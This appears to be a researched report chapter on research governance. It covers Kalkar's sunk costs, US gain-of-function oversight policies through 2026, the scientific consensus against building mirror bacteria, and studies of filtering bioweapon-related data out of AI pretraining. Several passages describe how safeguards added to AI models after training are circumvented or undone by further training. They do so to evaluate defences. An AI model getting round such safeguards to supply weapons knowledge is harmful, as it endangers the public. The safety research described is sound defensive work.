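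Keck thought the government missed its best chance, between 1980 and 1982, to stop the project. Costs had risen drastically, and more and more experts, officials and members of parliament doubted that the breeder would ever be economical. The government instead added several billion marks, in his view to avoid abandoning the project halfway through construction.

Economists advise people to ignore sunk costs, which are costs that can't be recovered. Even someone who follows this advice will find a half-built plant harder to cancel than a planned one. Suppose a plant costs six billion marks and will bring benefits worth four billion. Before construction it is a bad investment. Once the builders have spent three billion, finishing it costs only three billion more and brings four billion in benefits, so it makes sense to continue. The plant at Kalkar needed the Bundestag's approval to operate,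 but the Bundestag set no limit on spending, so every year of building made finishing the plant look more worthwhile.

This reasoning only works if the benefits are real, and Keck found that the companies involved had doubted them from the beginning. The manufacturers earned money from the work, so they had no reason to tell the government it was wasting its money. In 1969 the research ministry tested the confidence of the firms developing a steam-cooled breeder by telling them either to contribute their own money or to agree to end the project, and they agreed to end it. At Kalkar the ministry let the manufacturers pay their share out of their profits on the contract, so it could not learn from their contribution whether they believed in the project.

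Sunk costs only partly explain why nobody stopped the project between 1981 and 1983. Pride and politics also mattered. The electricity companies greatly increased their contribution to Kalkar in those years, mainly because they feared that opponents of nuclear power would celebrate a cancellation as a victory. The majority's decision to leave costs out of its assessment also helped the project survive, because it kept the strongest economic objection from the one body whose advice parliament had promised to wait for.

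The state government refused the plant a licence after almost all the money had been spent. It was not the project's main sponsor, so it had less to explain to its voters if the plant stood idle.

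## Review before funding of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

An agency that funds research can refuse a project while it is still a proposal, whereas the state government refused the Kalkar reactor after it was finished. For half a century, American biologists and officials have tried to judge some experiments at the proposal stage because the result might be an organism more dangerous than those in nature.

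### The gene-splicing moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Nobody knew whether such bacteria might spread disease. In July 1974 a committee of American researchers, chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off some of these experiments until scientists could assess the hazards. The committee could not enforce the request, but researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, and that the most dangerous experiments should still wait.

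The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued rules on this model in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. NIH relaxed them in stages from the late 1970s, as tests and experience showed no sign of the harms people had feared. The rules still exist, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes "red tape for low-risk research".

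This moratorium could end quickly because researchers could learn safely by starting with harmless bacteria, taking more precautions than they expected to need, and watching for problems. That approach is less useful for an experiment meant to strengthen a virus that already kills people.

### The bird flu studies and the pause of 2014

"Gain-of-function" research alters an organism so that it gains a new trait or a stronger version of an old one. Only a small part of this research is controversial. In 2011 two teams with American government funding reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 sometimes infects people but does not spread easily between them, and the work suggested that it might evolve to do so.

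The public dispute began only after the teams had finished their experiments and sent their papers to journals. In December 2011 a federal advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, asked the journals to leave out important details. The altered viruses already existed, so the board could only advise on who should learn how the teams had made them. It reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended such work for about a year. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, then introduced a review of similar H5N1 proposals before funding.

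Accidents in 2014 extended concern to laboratory safety in general. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed were dead. Weeks later, government researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. Neither case involved gain-of-function research. That October, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, and NIH identified 21 affected projects.

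During the pause, NIH commissioned an assessment of risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. Records of laboratory accidents were too poor to estimate absolute probabilities reliably, so the firm mainly compared altered strains with natural ones. Such a comparison can help identify which experiments add most to the risk, but not whether the total risk is acceptable. In 2016 the advisory board recommended an extra review, before funding, for a small subset of gain-of-function research. It also asked the government to consider ways of overseeing such research regardless of who funded it. The government adopted the review but applied it only to research it funded.

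### How the review of 2017 worked

HHS introduced the new system in December 2017 and lifted the pause, according to ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*. ASPR is the department's office for health emergencies. The system covered pathogens that were likely to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death, and that researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent. A proposal went through five steps:

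1. Scientific reviewers judged its merit.
2. If the agency was considering paying for it, agency staff decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen. At NIH's infectious disease institute, a programme officer flagged possible cases and a committee decided which to refer.
3. The applicants could accept a review by the department, change or remove the work that required one, or submit a new proposal.
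4. A group of HHS officials examined the risks, the benefits and the laboratory's ability to work safely.
5. The group gave advice, and the funding agency made the decision. The agency could attach conditions to the grant, and had to report its decision to the group and to the White House science office.

The group applied eight criteria. The science had to be sound, and the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. The potential benefits to society had to justify the risks, and there had to be no safer way of answering the same question equally well. The researchers and their institution had to be able to prevent accidents and respond to them. They also had to communicate the results responsibly, and the type of funding had to allow continued oversight. Finally, the work had to be ethically justifiable.

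Weighing benefits against risks was probably the hardest of these tasks, because specialists disputed the benefits and did not agree that the research had ever caused an outbreak. Auditors interviewed eight experts for GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven said this research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. Seven agreed that it could be dangerous. The literature the auditors reviewed identified no outbreak that had definitely come from such work, although one expert was convinced that the COVID-19 pandemic had, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible.

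### Four projects in seven years

ASPR's *Research Reviews* lists every project that reached the group.

| Year referred | The group's advice | What NIH did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (two projects) | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019, with conditions |
| 2019 | Work on enhanced pathogens not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the rest of the project |
| 2024 | Work on enhanced pathogens not acceptable as proposed | Funded nothing |

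In 2023, GAO gave a different account of the 2019 project. It reported that the group had found the work acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded the project after the researchers switched to other methods. HHS does not publish proposals it has not funded, so outsiders cannot determine which account is correct. In both accounts, NIH did not pay for the work on enhanced pathogens.

The two approved projects, both on bird flu, had received their grants in 2013 and lost permission for part of their work during the pause. NIH therefore never used this system to start a new project on enhanced pathogens. Judging by the results, the reviewers were strict with the few proposals they received.

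The number of reviews may have been small for innocent reasons. Few researchers may have wanted to do such experiments, and CDC and the Food and Drug Administration did not usually fund them. Applicants could also avoid review by dropping the risky part of a proposal, in which case the review requirement would have changed what researchers did without adding to the number of reviews.

A less reassuring explanation is that the group could examine only what a funding agency sent it, and the agency was already considering paying for the work. Another is that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". HHS and CDC officials agreed that more clarity would help, while NIH officials considered the criteria adequate. Yet NIH's infectious disease institute had written extra guidance telling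 its staff to refer doubtful cases. The advisory board also found that NIH referred few projects, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know.

GAO did not count the projects that should have gone to review but did not, so their number is unknown. The system was also harder to judge because HHS would not publish its reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied the criteria. Officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this research, which is a good reason to withhold names but a weaker one to withhold the group's range of expertise.

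### Deciding which work must be reviewed

Some projects stayed out of review because HHS's definition of the danger excluded viruses found in nature, however great their pandemic potential, as well as surveillance and vaccine development. One such project was funded by a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit organisation that studied bat coronaviruses. NIH officials told GAO that the project fell outside the system because nobody had shown that these viruses infected people. They also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more harmful or transmissible in humans. When the researchers reported that they had made hybrid viruses, NIH added a condition to the grant requiring them to stop if the hybrids grew more than a stated amount.

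Officials had to classify the viruses by what people already knew about them, although the project's purpose was to find out how dangerous they were. The advisers of 1949 had a similar problem, because only a test explosion could show whether a hydrogen bomb would work. NIH's growth limit was a sensible response because it did not depend on a correct forecast. But such a limit takes effect only after researchers have made the virus, and NIH relied on them to report the result.

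A list of named pathogens avoids some of this guesswork. The Federal Select Agent Program registers and inspects laboratories, including private ones, that hold any pathogen on its list. Researchers can easily tell whether the list covers their work, but officials have to foresee which pathogens belong on it. In April 2021 an institution voluntarily told the programme about a planned coronavirus experiment, and that November the CDC added that type of hybrid virus to the list. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University reported a different hybrid, which the new entry did not cover.

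CDC could have listed the COVID-19 virus itself, but then every laboratory that found it in a patient's sample would have had to report it. In an emergency, CDC could legally exempt laboratories from such rules for no more than 60 days. It left the virus off the list to avoid slowing testing and the development of treatments, so the programme did not oversee risky research on it.

### From review to prohibition, 2024 to 2026

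In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy. NIH told applicants that researchers would first decide whether their own work fell into one of two categories, then assess its risks and benefits with a committee at their institution and get NIH's approval. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that the policy "vastly expands" the pathogens and experiments that need review and places substantial new burdens on institutions.

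The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to revise or replace it and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days later, in an *Implementation Update*, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work. In June, as the University of Maine told its researchers, NIH ended support for projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. New rules were due under the order within months, but in September the magazine Reason (2025) complained that the deadlines had passed and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky research on viruses.

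The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026. The policy differs from the 2017 system in both purpose and procedure.

| | Review of 2017 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Research on pathogens with pandemic potential that someone has enhanced | Research on any biological agent that could have one of seven dangerous outcomes and seriously harm society |
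| Who first identifies it | The funding agency | The researcher, in writing, and then the institution |
| Who reviews it | HHS officials whose names are secret | An independent body that must name its members |
| Main question | Do the benefits justify the risks? | Does the work fall under the ban? |
| Who decides on funding | The funding agency, after advice | The funding agency, after advice, but it may not fund banned work |

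The ban covers research that is meant to produce one of the seven outcomes, produces one or has a "substantial risk" of producing one. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible and re-creating an extinct one. A footnote adds creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The independent body reviews work that might lead to one of these outcomes and advises the agency on whether the researchers' plan will prevent that outcome. Reviews normally take up to 90 days, but agencies can ask for one within 30 days in a declared health emergency or for work critical to national security.

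Some of the changes address criticisms of the old system. Each year the new body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous, so review no longer depends entirely on referrals. Researchers must also keep checking their work after they receive the money. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their funding and, for up to five years, the right to apply for more.

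The policy's definitions remain uncertain. Research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This is clearer than "reasonably anticipated", but specialists can still disagree about which likelihoods are trivial. According to a footnote, people should also weigh possible medical benefits against harm to society, but the policy does not explain how to do this for work it bans outright.

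Scientists have criticised the policy as potentially too lax or too restrictive. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too tightly. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, believes the policy's purpose is to deter research on infectious disease in general. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could hinder the country's response to outbreaks, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports.

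The 2025 suspension offers some evidence for the second complaint. It halted 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the halted work concerned antibodies and did not directly involve making a pathogen more dangerous. These cases suggest that officials stopped research that few people would have called a pandemic risk, although a few needless suspensions might be justified if the policy prevents a pandemic.

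In late 2026 the new review was still not fully in place. The government had until 18 October to set up the independent body, but in early December ASPR was still promising further details on its website. The policy gives two different deadlines for the agencies' guidance, 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. The suspension continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists, so in practice researchers still faced a moratorium about a year and a half after it began. The 2014 pause lasted more than three years. Berg's colleagues, by contrast, met at Asilomar seven months after their letter and agreed on how to resume. They wanted to return to their own experiments, while the officials who wrote the later rules lost little by taking longer.

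### Work that does not need a federal grant

A funding agency can control research without waiting for a new law, by refusing a grant or attaching conditions to it. But a laboratory that does not need the agency's money can do the research anyway.

White House officials told GAO that when they designed the 2017 system, they understood that the federal government paid for most research of this kind. They could not say how much was privately funded. The Select Agent Program covers private laboratories only if they hold a listed pathogen. GAO warned that an accident could therefore come from "unknown actors in unknown locations".

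The 2026 policy narrows the gap. Any institution that receives federal money for the life sciences must check all its research in the field and report potentially dangerous work each year, even if someone else pays for it. Institutions without such money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Those that don't may find it harder to get federal grants and contracts later, but a company that wants neither has little reason to comply. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require legislation. The policy also does not ban purely computational work, such as designing new biological agents with software, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved.

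American money has also given NIH influence abroad. One of the two bird flu teams of 2011 worked in the Netherlands. When NIH ends support for projects in some countries, American taxpayers no longer pay for dangerous experiments there, but NIH also gives up the conditions and progress reports that come with a grant. A foreign laboratory that finds another funder can continue the same work, and NIH may never learn the results.

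## The call not to build mirror bacteria, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 a group of scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror bacteria, advised that nobody should. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, whereas the hydrogen bomb's critics in 1949 thought that weapon could be ready within five years. The American policy that stopped federal funding for the most dangerous pathogen research in July 2026 also covers mirror bacteria, which nobody has ever made.

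### Life with the opposite handedness

Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can already make some of the reversed versions, which interest drug developers because the body breaks them down slowly. In a mirror bacterium, every chiral molecule would be reversed. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse them all at once, so such a bacterium will exist only if someone builds it.

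A mirror bacterium would live much as an ordinary one does, but its contact with other life would make it dangerous. Immune systems recognise invaders largely through molecules that fit together, and the bacterium's reversed molecules might not fit. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to consume it. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants while spreading like an invasive species. It also argued that they might not starve for lack of food with the right handedness, because nature contains plenty of nutrients with no handedness.

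The evidence that mirror bacteria would be dangerous was indirect. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted an early step in the immune response and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Nobody could test a mirror bacterium without making one, much as nobody could prove that a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding it. Testing the bacterium would also carry a risk that a bomb test did not, because the bacterium could escape and keep multiplying.

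### How the enthusiasts changed their minds

The first warning came in 1992, soon after chemists made the first mirror-image protein. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, scientists wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life". Few biologists paid attention, because such organisms seemed a distant prospect.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the National Science Foundation (NSF), and mirror bacteria became a favourite. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalling that everybody "thought this was cool". According to The Biologist, the NSF awarded $4 million that year to a group that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic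 mirror cells". Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, received some of the early NSF funding. Funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

No immunologist attended the Virginia meeting, and the people who did attend did not know one another's fields well. Glass told Ornes that chemists had not realised how far biologists had come in building cells from scratch, and that biologists had not realised how large the mirror molecules made by chemists had become.

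The doubts came from outside the field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic biological risks, began supporting biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries about mirror life to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one. By early 2024 a larger group that included Adamala was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity.

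Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was unworried at first because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He then considered that the cells that must first detect and capture an invader use chiral receptors, so the body might never detect the infection. Glass changed his mind in early 2024, after going through the arguments with Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy. He concluded that much of his work over 20 years could be helping to make a catastrophe possible.

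Adamala and Glass had grants and reputations tied to this research, so their reversal is better evidence of a real problem than the same warning from outsiders would be. It also shows how much depends on who attends a meeting, because the immunology that changed their minds was mostly available in 2019.

### The advice of December 2024

The article in *Science* had 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates, and came with a 299-page technical report. The authors worked in fields including synthetic biology, immunology, ecology, evolution and biosecurity. They wrote that most of them had initially doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. They thought that nobody would be able to create mirror life for probably ten years or more, and that doing so would take a great deal of money and substantial technical progress.

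Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to build one. The researchers wanted governments and institutions to forbid research aimed at creating mirror organisms, and funders to refuse to fund it.

They rejected the compromise of building a weakened bacterium that could survive only in a laboratory. It might evolve, or human error might let it escape, and even if neither happened, other people could use the same methods to make a version without the safeguards.

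The scientists who called for mirror bacteria not to be built wanted to intervene before anyone was ready to assemble a living cell. They proposed preventing the production of two earlier components, a complete mirror genome and a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They also suggested monitoring purchases of some of the ingredients. Anyone trying to make a mirror bacterium would then face several difficult and expensive steps.

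They wanted most related work to continue. They asked for no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs or research and supported most work on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness. They also suggested studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which does not require a mirror organism.

### Moratorium calls and one binding rule

Some of the authors founded a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to continue the discussion, and scientists met in Manchester and elsewhere during 2025. By spring 2026, Ornes reports, UNESCO had recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. Experts at a UK Government Office for Science roundtable also recommended preventing the creation of mirror organisms that can replicate, according to the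 Wikipedia article *Mirror-image life*.

The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) likewise found few foreseeable benefits beyond "satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambitions". In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and enable more people to attempt it, as Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

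Speakers at a US National Academies workshop in September 2025 were less united. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), list points made by individual speakers and state that these do not represent a consensus. One speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another said it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. James Smith, who leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, wanted work to pause at unambiguous technical milestones while people reviewed the evidence.

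These bodies can advise a laboratory but cannot stop it. The American funding policy can stop a laboratory that wants federal money. But the policy does not mention mirror genomes or any other component, so officials will have to decide whether work on a component comes close enough to the banned outcome to need review. No government had yet banned the research by law, according to the September 2026 feature on Huxiu (虎嗅网).

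The restraint appears to be holding. Ireland reported in July 2026 that no research group was known to be working on a mirror organism. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) still put the possible creation of one 10 to 30 years away. But nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in the two years since the warning, so its absence is weak evidence that the advice works.

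The number of institutions involved also makes the agreement look more independent than it is. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund has eleven of the article's authors on its advisory committee and asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds it and had paid for Esvelt's early work. Matthew Nicotra, another author of the article, helped write both the November guide and a strategy against mirror life for the research organisation RAND. Much of the later advice repeats one analysis without testing it afresh, though none of this makes the warning wrong.

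### The dispute over the ribosome

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes mirror molecules and considers mirror organisms "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others argue that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature and could mean losing medical benefits. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that he ranked mirror life at about "position 382" among threats to humanity. He thought too much was unknown for anyone to assess the risk properly.

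Other critics point out that some sugars on the surface of ordinary microbes already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system can recognise both. This suggests that a mirror bacterium might not be completely invisible to the immune system, but the body might still react too slowly or too weakly, which is what worried Hand. Both sides favour experiments with mirror molecules, which could narrow this disagreement.

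Esvelt overstates his case when he says that nobody has seriously challenged the claim that mirror life could be catastrophic, and that the main uncertainty is which bacterium would be worst. Participants at the National Academies workshop still questioned whether mirror organisms could survive in nature and whether natural predators could attack them. But restraint is justified even without Esvelt's confidence. We would lose little by not building a living mirror bacterium, so even a small chance of irreversible harm is reason enough not to.

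That argument weakens as the proposed limit moves closer to useful research. Most of the disagreement is about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that cells use to make proteins. Adamala sees it as the natural place to stop, because she thinks going from there to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop it because it might produce mirror proteins for medicine more efficiently than chemistry can, and he thinks making an organism would require much more than a ribosome.

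| Possible stopping point | Position of the scientists | Main loss from stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| Individual mirror molecules | The 2024 authors want this work to continue | Promising drugs and research tools |
| Mirror ribosome | Adamala would stop here; Zhu would not | A possibly cheaper way to make mirror proteins |
| Complete mirror genome or set of proteins | The 2024 authors would prevent both | Little that smaller sets of molecules cannot provide |
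| Living mirror bacterium | Almost nobody proposes to build one | Knowledge about how life works |

Ellington, who doubts the danger, told the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. People can therefore agree on which research step is critical without agreeing on how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. They still have to decide how much medical research to give up for an earlier warning.

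### Why agreement came quickly

Within two years of the article, Adamala said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in mirror bacteria had agreed not to make them, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Four features of the case may explain this agreement.

One explanation for the agreement is that no company had a product to protect. The chemist Jack Szostak, one of the 38 authors, said that researchers had once proposed using mirror cells to mass-produce mirror molecules, but that better chemical methods had made this unnecessary. He said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that the other motive for building the cells was the challenge itself. The dispute over the ribosome supports this explanation, because agreement broke down where a commercial use seemed plausible. Agreement on mirror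 bacteria may also break down later. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that Glass can imagine a drug company promising to keep its mirror bacteria safely contained.

There were also few capable laboratories, which made it possible to consult most of the people who mattered. Smith told the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that people estimate creating mirror life would cost $500 million to $1 billion. Most laboratories currently cannot afford that, but the UN board expects the cost to fall. The geneticist George Church, another co-author, thinks someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work.

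The medical benefits were mostly available by other means, as both WHO and the 2024 paper argued. This is true of a living mirror bacterium, but less clearly true of a mirror ribosome. Scientists would still lose a chance to learn about the origin and design of life, which had drawn many of them to the work.

A clear technical boundary explains less of the support for the call. A living mirror cell is easy to distinguish from a mirror protein, which made the general principle easy to endorse. But people disagree about where to draw the boundary once they try to draw it early enough to be useful.

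Most of these conditions already held in 2019, when the scientists in Virginia wanted to go ahead with building mirror bacteria. No product was near the market, no laboratory could build a mirror cell, and the difference between a cell and a molecule was as clear as it is now. The scientists changed their minds after examining the danger with people who understood immunity and ecology. The favourable conditions meant that they gave up little by acting on what they learned.

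They may also have found it easier to stop because the organism would endanger its makers. A country with a hydrogen bomb could hope to gain from it, but a mirror bacterium might spread back to the country that released it. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) nevertheless warn that someone might build one, believing it to be a controllable weapon. They advise the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so.

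### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Commercial interest is the clearest difference between mirror bacteria and AI. Companies already sell frontier models, and a more capable model is usually their next product. Adamala gave up a research goal, but an AI company that renounced a widely useful capability would lose customers. It would lose less revenue by renouncing a skill such as helping someone make a pathogen, which has few legitimate buyers.

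Only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs, much as only a few groups could try to build mirror life. But a thief can copy a finished model, and other developers may later match its abilities with less money. An agreement among the leading companies could therefore delay dangerous capabilities but not permanently prevent them.

Whether people can get the benefits another way depends on the capability. Human experts can look for software flaws, though more slowly than a good model. But if a company wants AI to do AI research because it is faster than people, no slower method will replace it. Developers also tend to weigh benefits against dangers after they have built a model. At a meeting at WHO in Geneva, Anna Koivuniemi of Google DeepMind described how the company consulted fifty scientists about AlphaFold, its model for predicting protein structures, according to GESDA's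 *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The company had already produced the results, and the scientists were advising on whether to share them.

The technical boundary is the hardest condition to reproduce for AI. A mirror cell needs a mirror genome or an equivalent set of genes, so preventing anyone from making those genes also prevents them from making the cell. Nobody has found a component that every dangerous AI capability needs and that harmless ones can do without. AI capabilities also develop gradually, so experts can test the same model and disagree about whether it has a dangerous capability. The nearest equivalent to the mirror genome may be training data that one dangerous skill depends on and few useful skills need.

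## Leaving dangerous biology out of AI training data

Some AI developers have already chosen to leave a single capability out of a model. They removed certain data before pretraining, so the model never learned from it. Most of this work concerns biology, where some of the dangerous knowledge is in recognisable data, such as the genomes of particular viruses.

The usual alternative is to train a model on everything and restrict it afterwards. A developer can train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or add a separate program that blocks them. Either way, the knowledge stays in the model, and users keep finding ways to get it out. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", altering a trained model to erase what it knows about a subject, but the knowledge tends to come back after a little more training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*,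 conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it.

Leaving dangerous biology out of training data matters most for open-weight models. Anyone can download and change the parameters of such a model (the numbers that training adjusts). The developer can't monitor how people use the copies or recall them.

Developers who filter training data also have to decide earlier, before they can test the finished model. By contrast, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests of the finished models could not rule out that they would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

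### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a model of genetic sequences. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed it with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities and released it in February 2025. It learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA by repeatedly predicting the next one. Biologists can use it to estimate whether a mutation will damage a gene, or to write new sequences. The developers published everything, including the parameters and the training data.

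They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. The ability they wanted to withhold was plausible. *From prompts to genomes*, a commentary on AI-designed DNA, notes that genetic models have now produced working viruses that infect bacteria, some of them quite unlike natural ones.

According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), the scientists building the model chose the exclusion with help from the laboratory of Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor of medicine and one of the model's co-authors. No regulator asked for it. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues' *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* adds that the scientists worked with outside experts who had warned about misuse after the first Evo model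 came out. That first model had already excluded the same viruses, so the warning cannot have originally prompted the exclusion.

The developers then tested Evo 2 on the excluded viruses and found that it predicted their sequences poorly. It could estimate how mutations affect bacterial and human proteins, but its estimates for proteins from viruses that infect people did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When the team tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were essentially random.

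These tests show that Evo 2 is bad at human viruses, but not how good it would otherwise have been, because nobody trained a second Evo 2 with the viruses included. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, made that comparison with smaller models that learn from proteins. The team, which included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. One test compared each model's predictions about mutations with laboratory results, using a rank correlation on which 1 means perfect agreement. Between the smallest and the largest size, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071:

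0.071 / 0.196 ≈ 36%

On all other proteins, the filtered model improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered one. Leaving out the viruses therefore removed almost two-thirds of the improvement on viruses and very little elsewhere. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, and for some other families the change was negligible or too uncertain to judge.

When the team removed data on only some groups of viruses, the models got worse mainly on those groups. The models had not inferred the properties of one family of viruses from what they knew about others, which is encouraging for developers who want to remove a narrow ability and keep related ones.

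### Deep Ignorance

The text that language models learn from isn't labelled by species, as genome collections are, and knowledge about pathogens turns up in textbooks, news stories and forum posts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering could still work. The researchers, mainly from the AI Security Institute and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, trained several language models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters each, on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models had the same architecture and amount of training, but some learned from filtered text.

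The filter had two stages. A simple program first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which the team had drawn from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A small language model could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strong version of the filter skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. The weak version used the second stage only in the final phase, where the small model classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless and the filter discarded 4.96 per cent of all documents. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

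The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions on subjects close to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. The standard set of such questions was easy to game. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

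On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but a method applied after pretraining suppressed the knowledge further. The effect of filtering lasted longer, however. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could resist. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

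The researchers also trained models on versions of the dangerous documents rewritten with false information, expecting this to further reduce the models' knowledge of dangerous biology. Instead, it often made the filtered models score higher on tests of that knowledge.

The experiment's comparison is very well controlled, but its models were weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the standard questions.

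### Anthropic's smaller effect

In the same month Anthropic published an experiment of its own. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models with and without it. On questions about such weapons, filtering lowered the score from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the filter took away this share of the model's advantage over guessing:

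(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Two-thirds of that advantage remained. The researchers could have reduced it further by setting the filter to discard more text, but performance in ordinary chemistry and biology would have declined first. At the setting they chose, performance did not decline significantly in any harmless subject.

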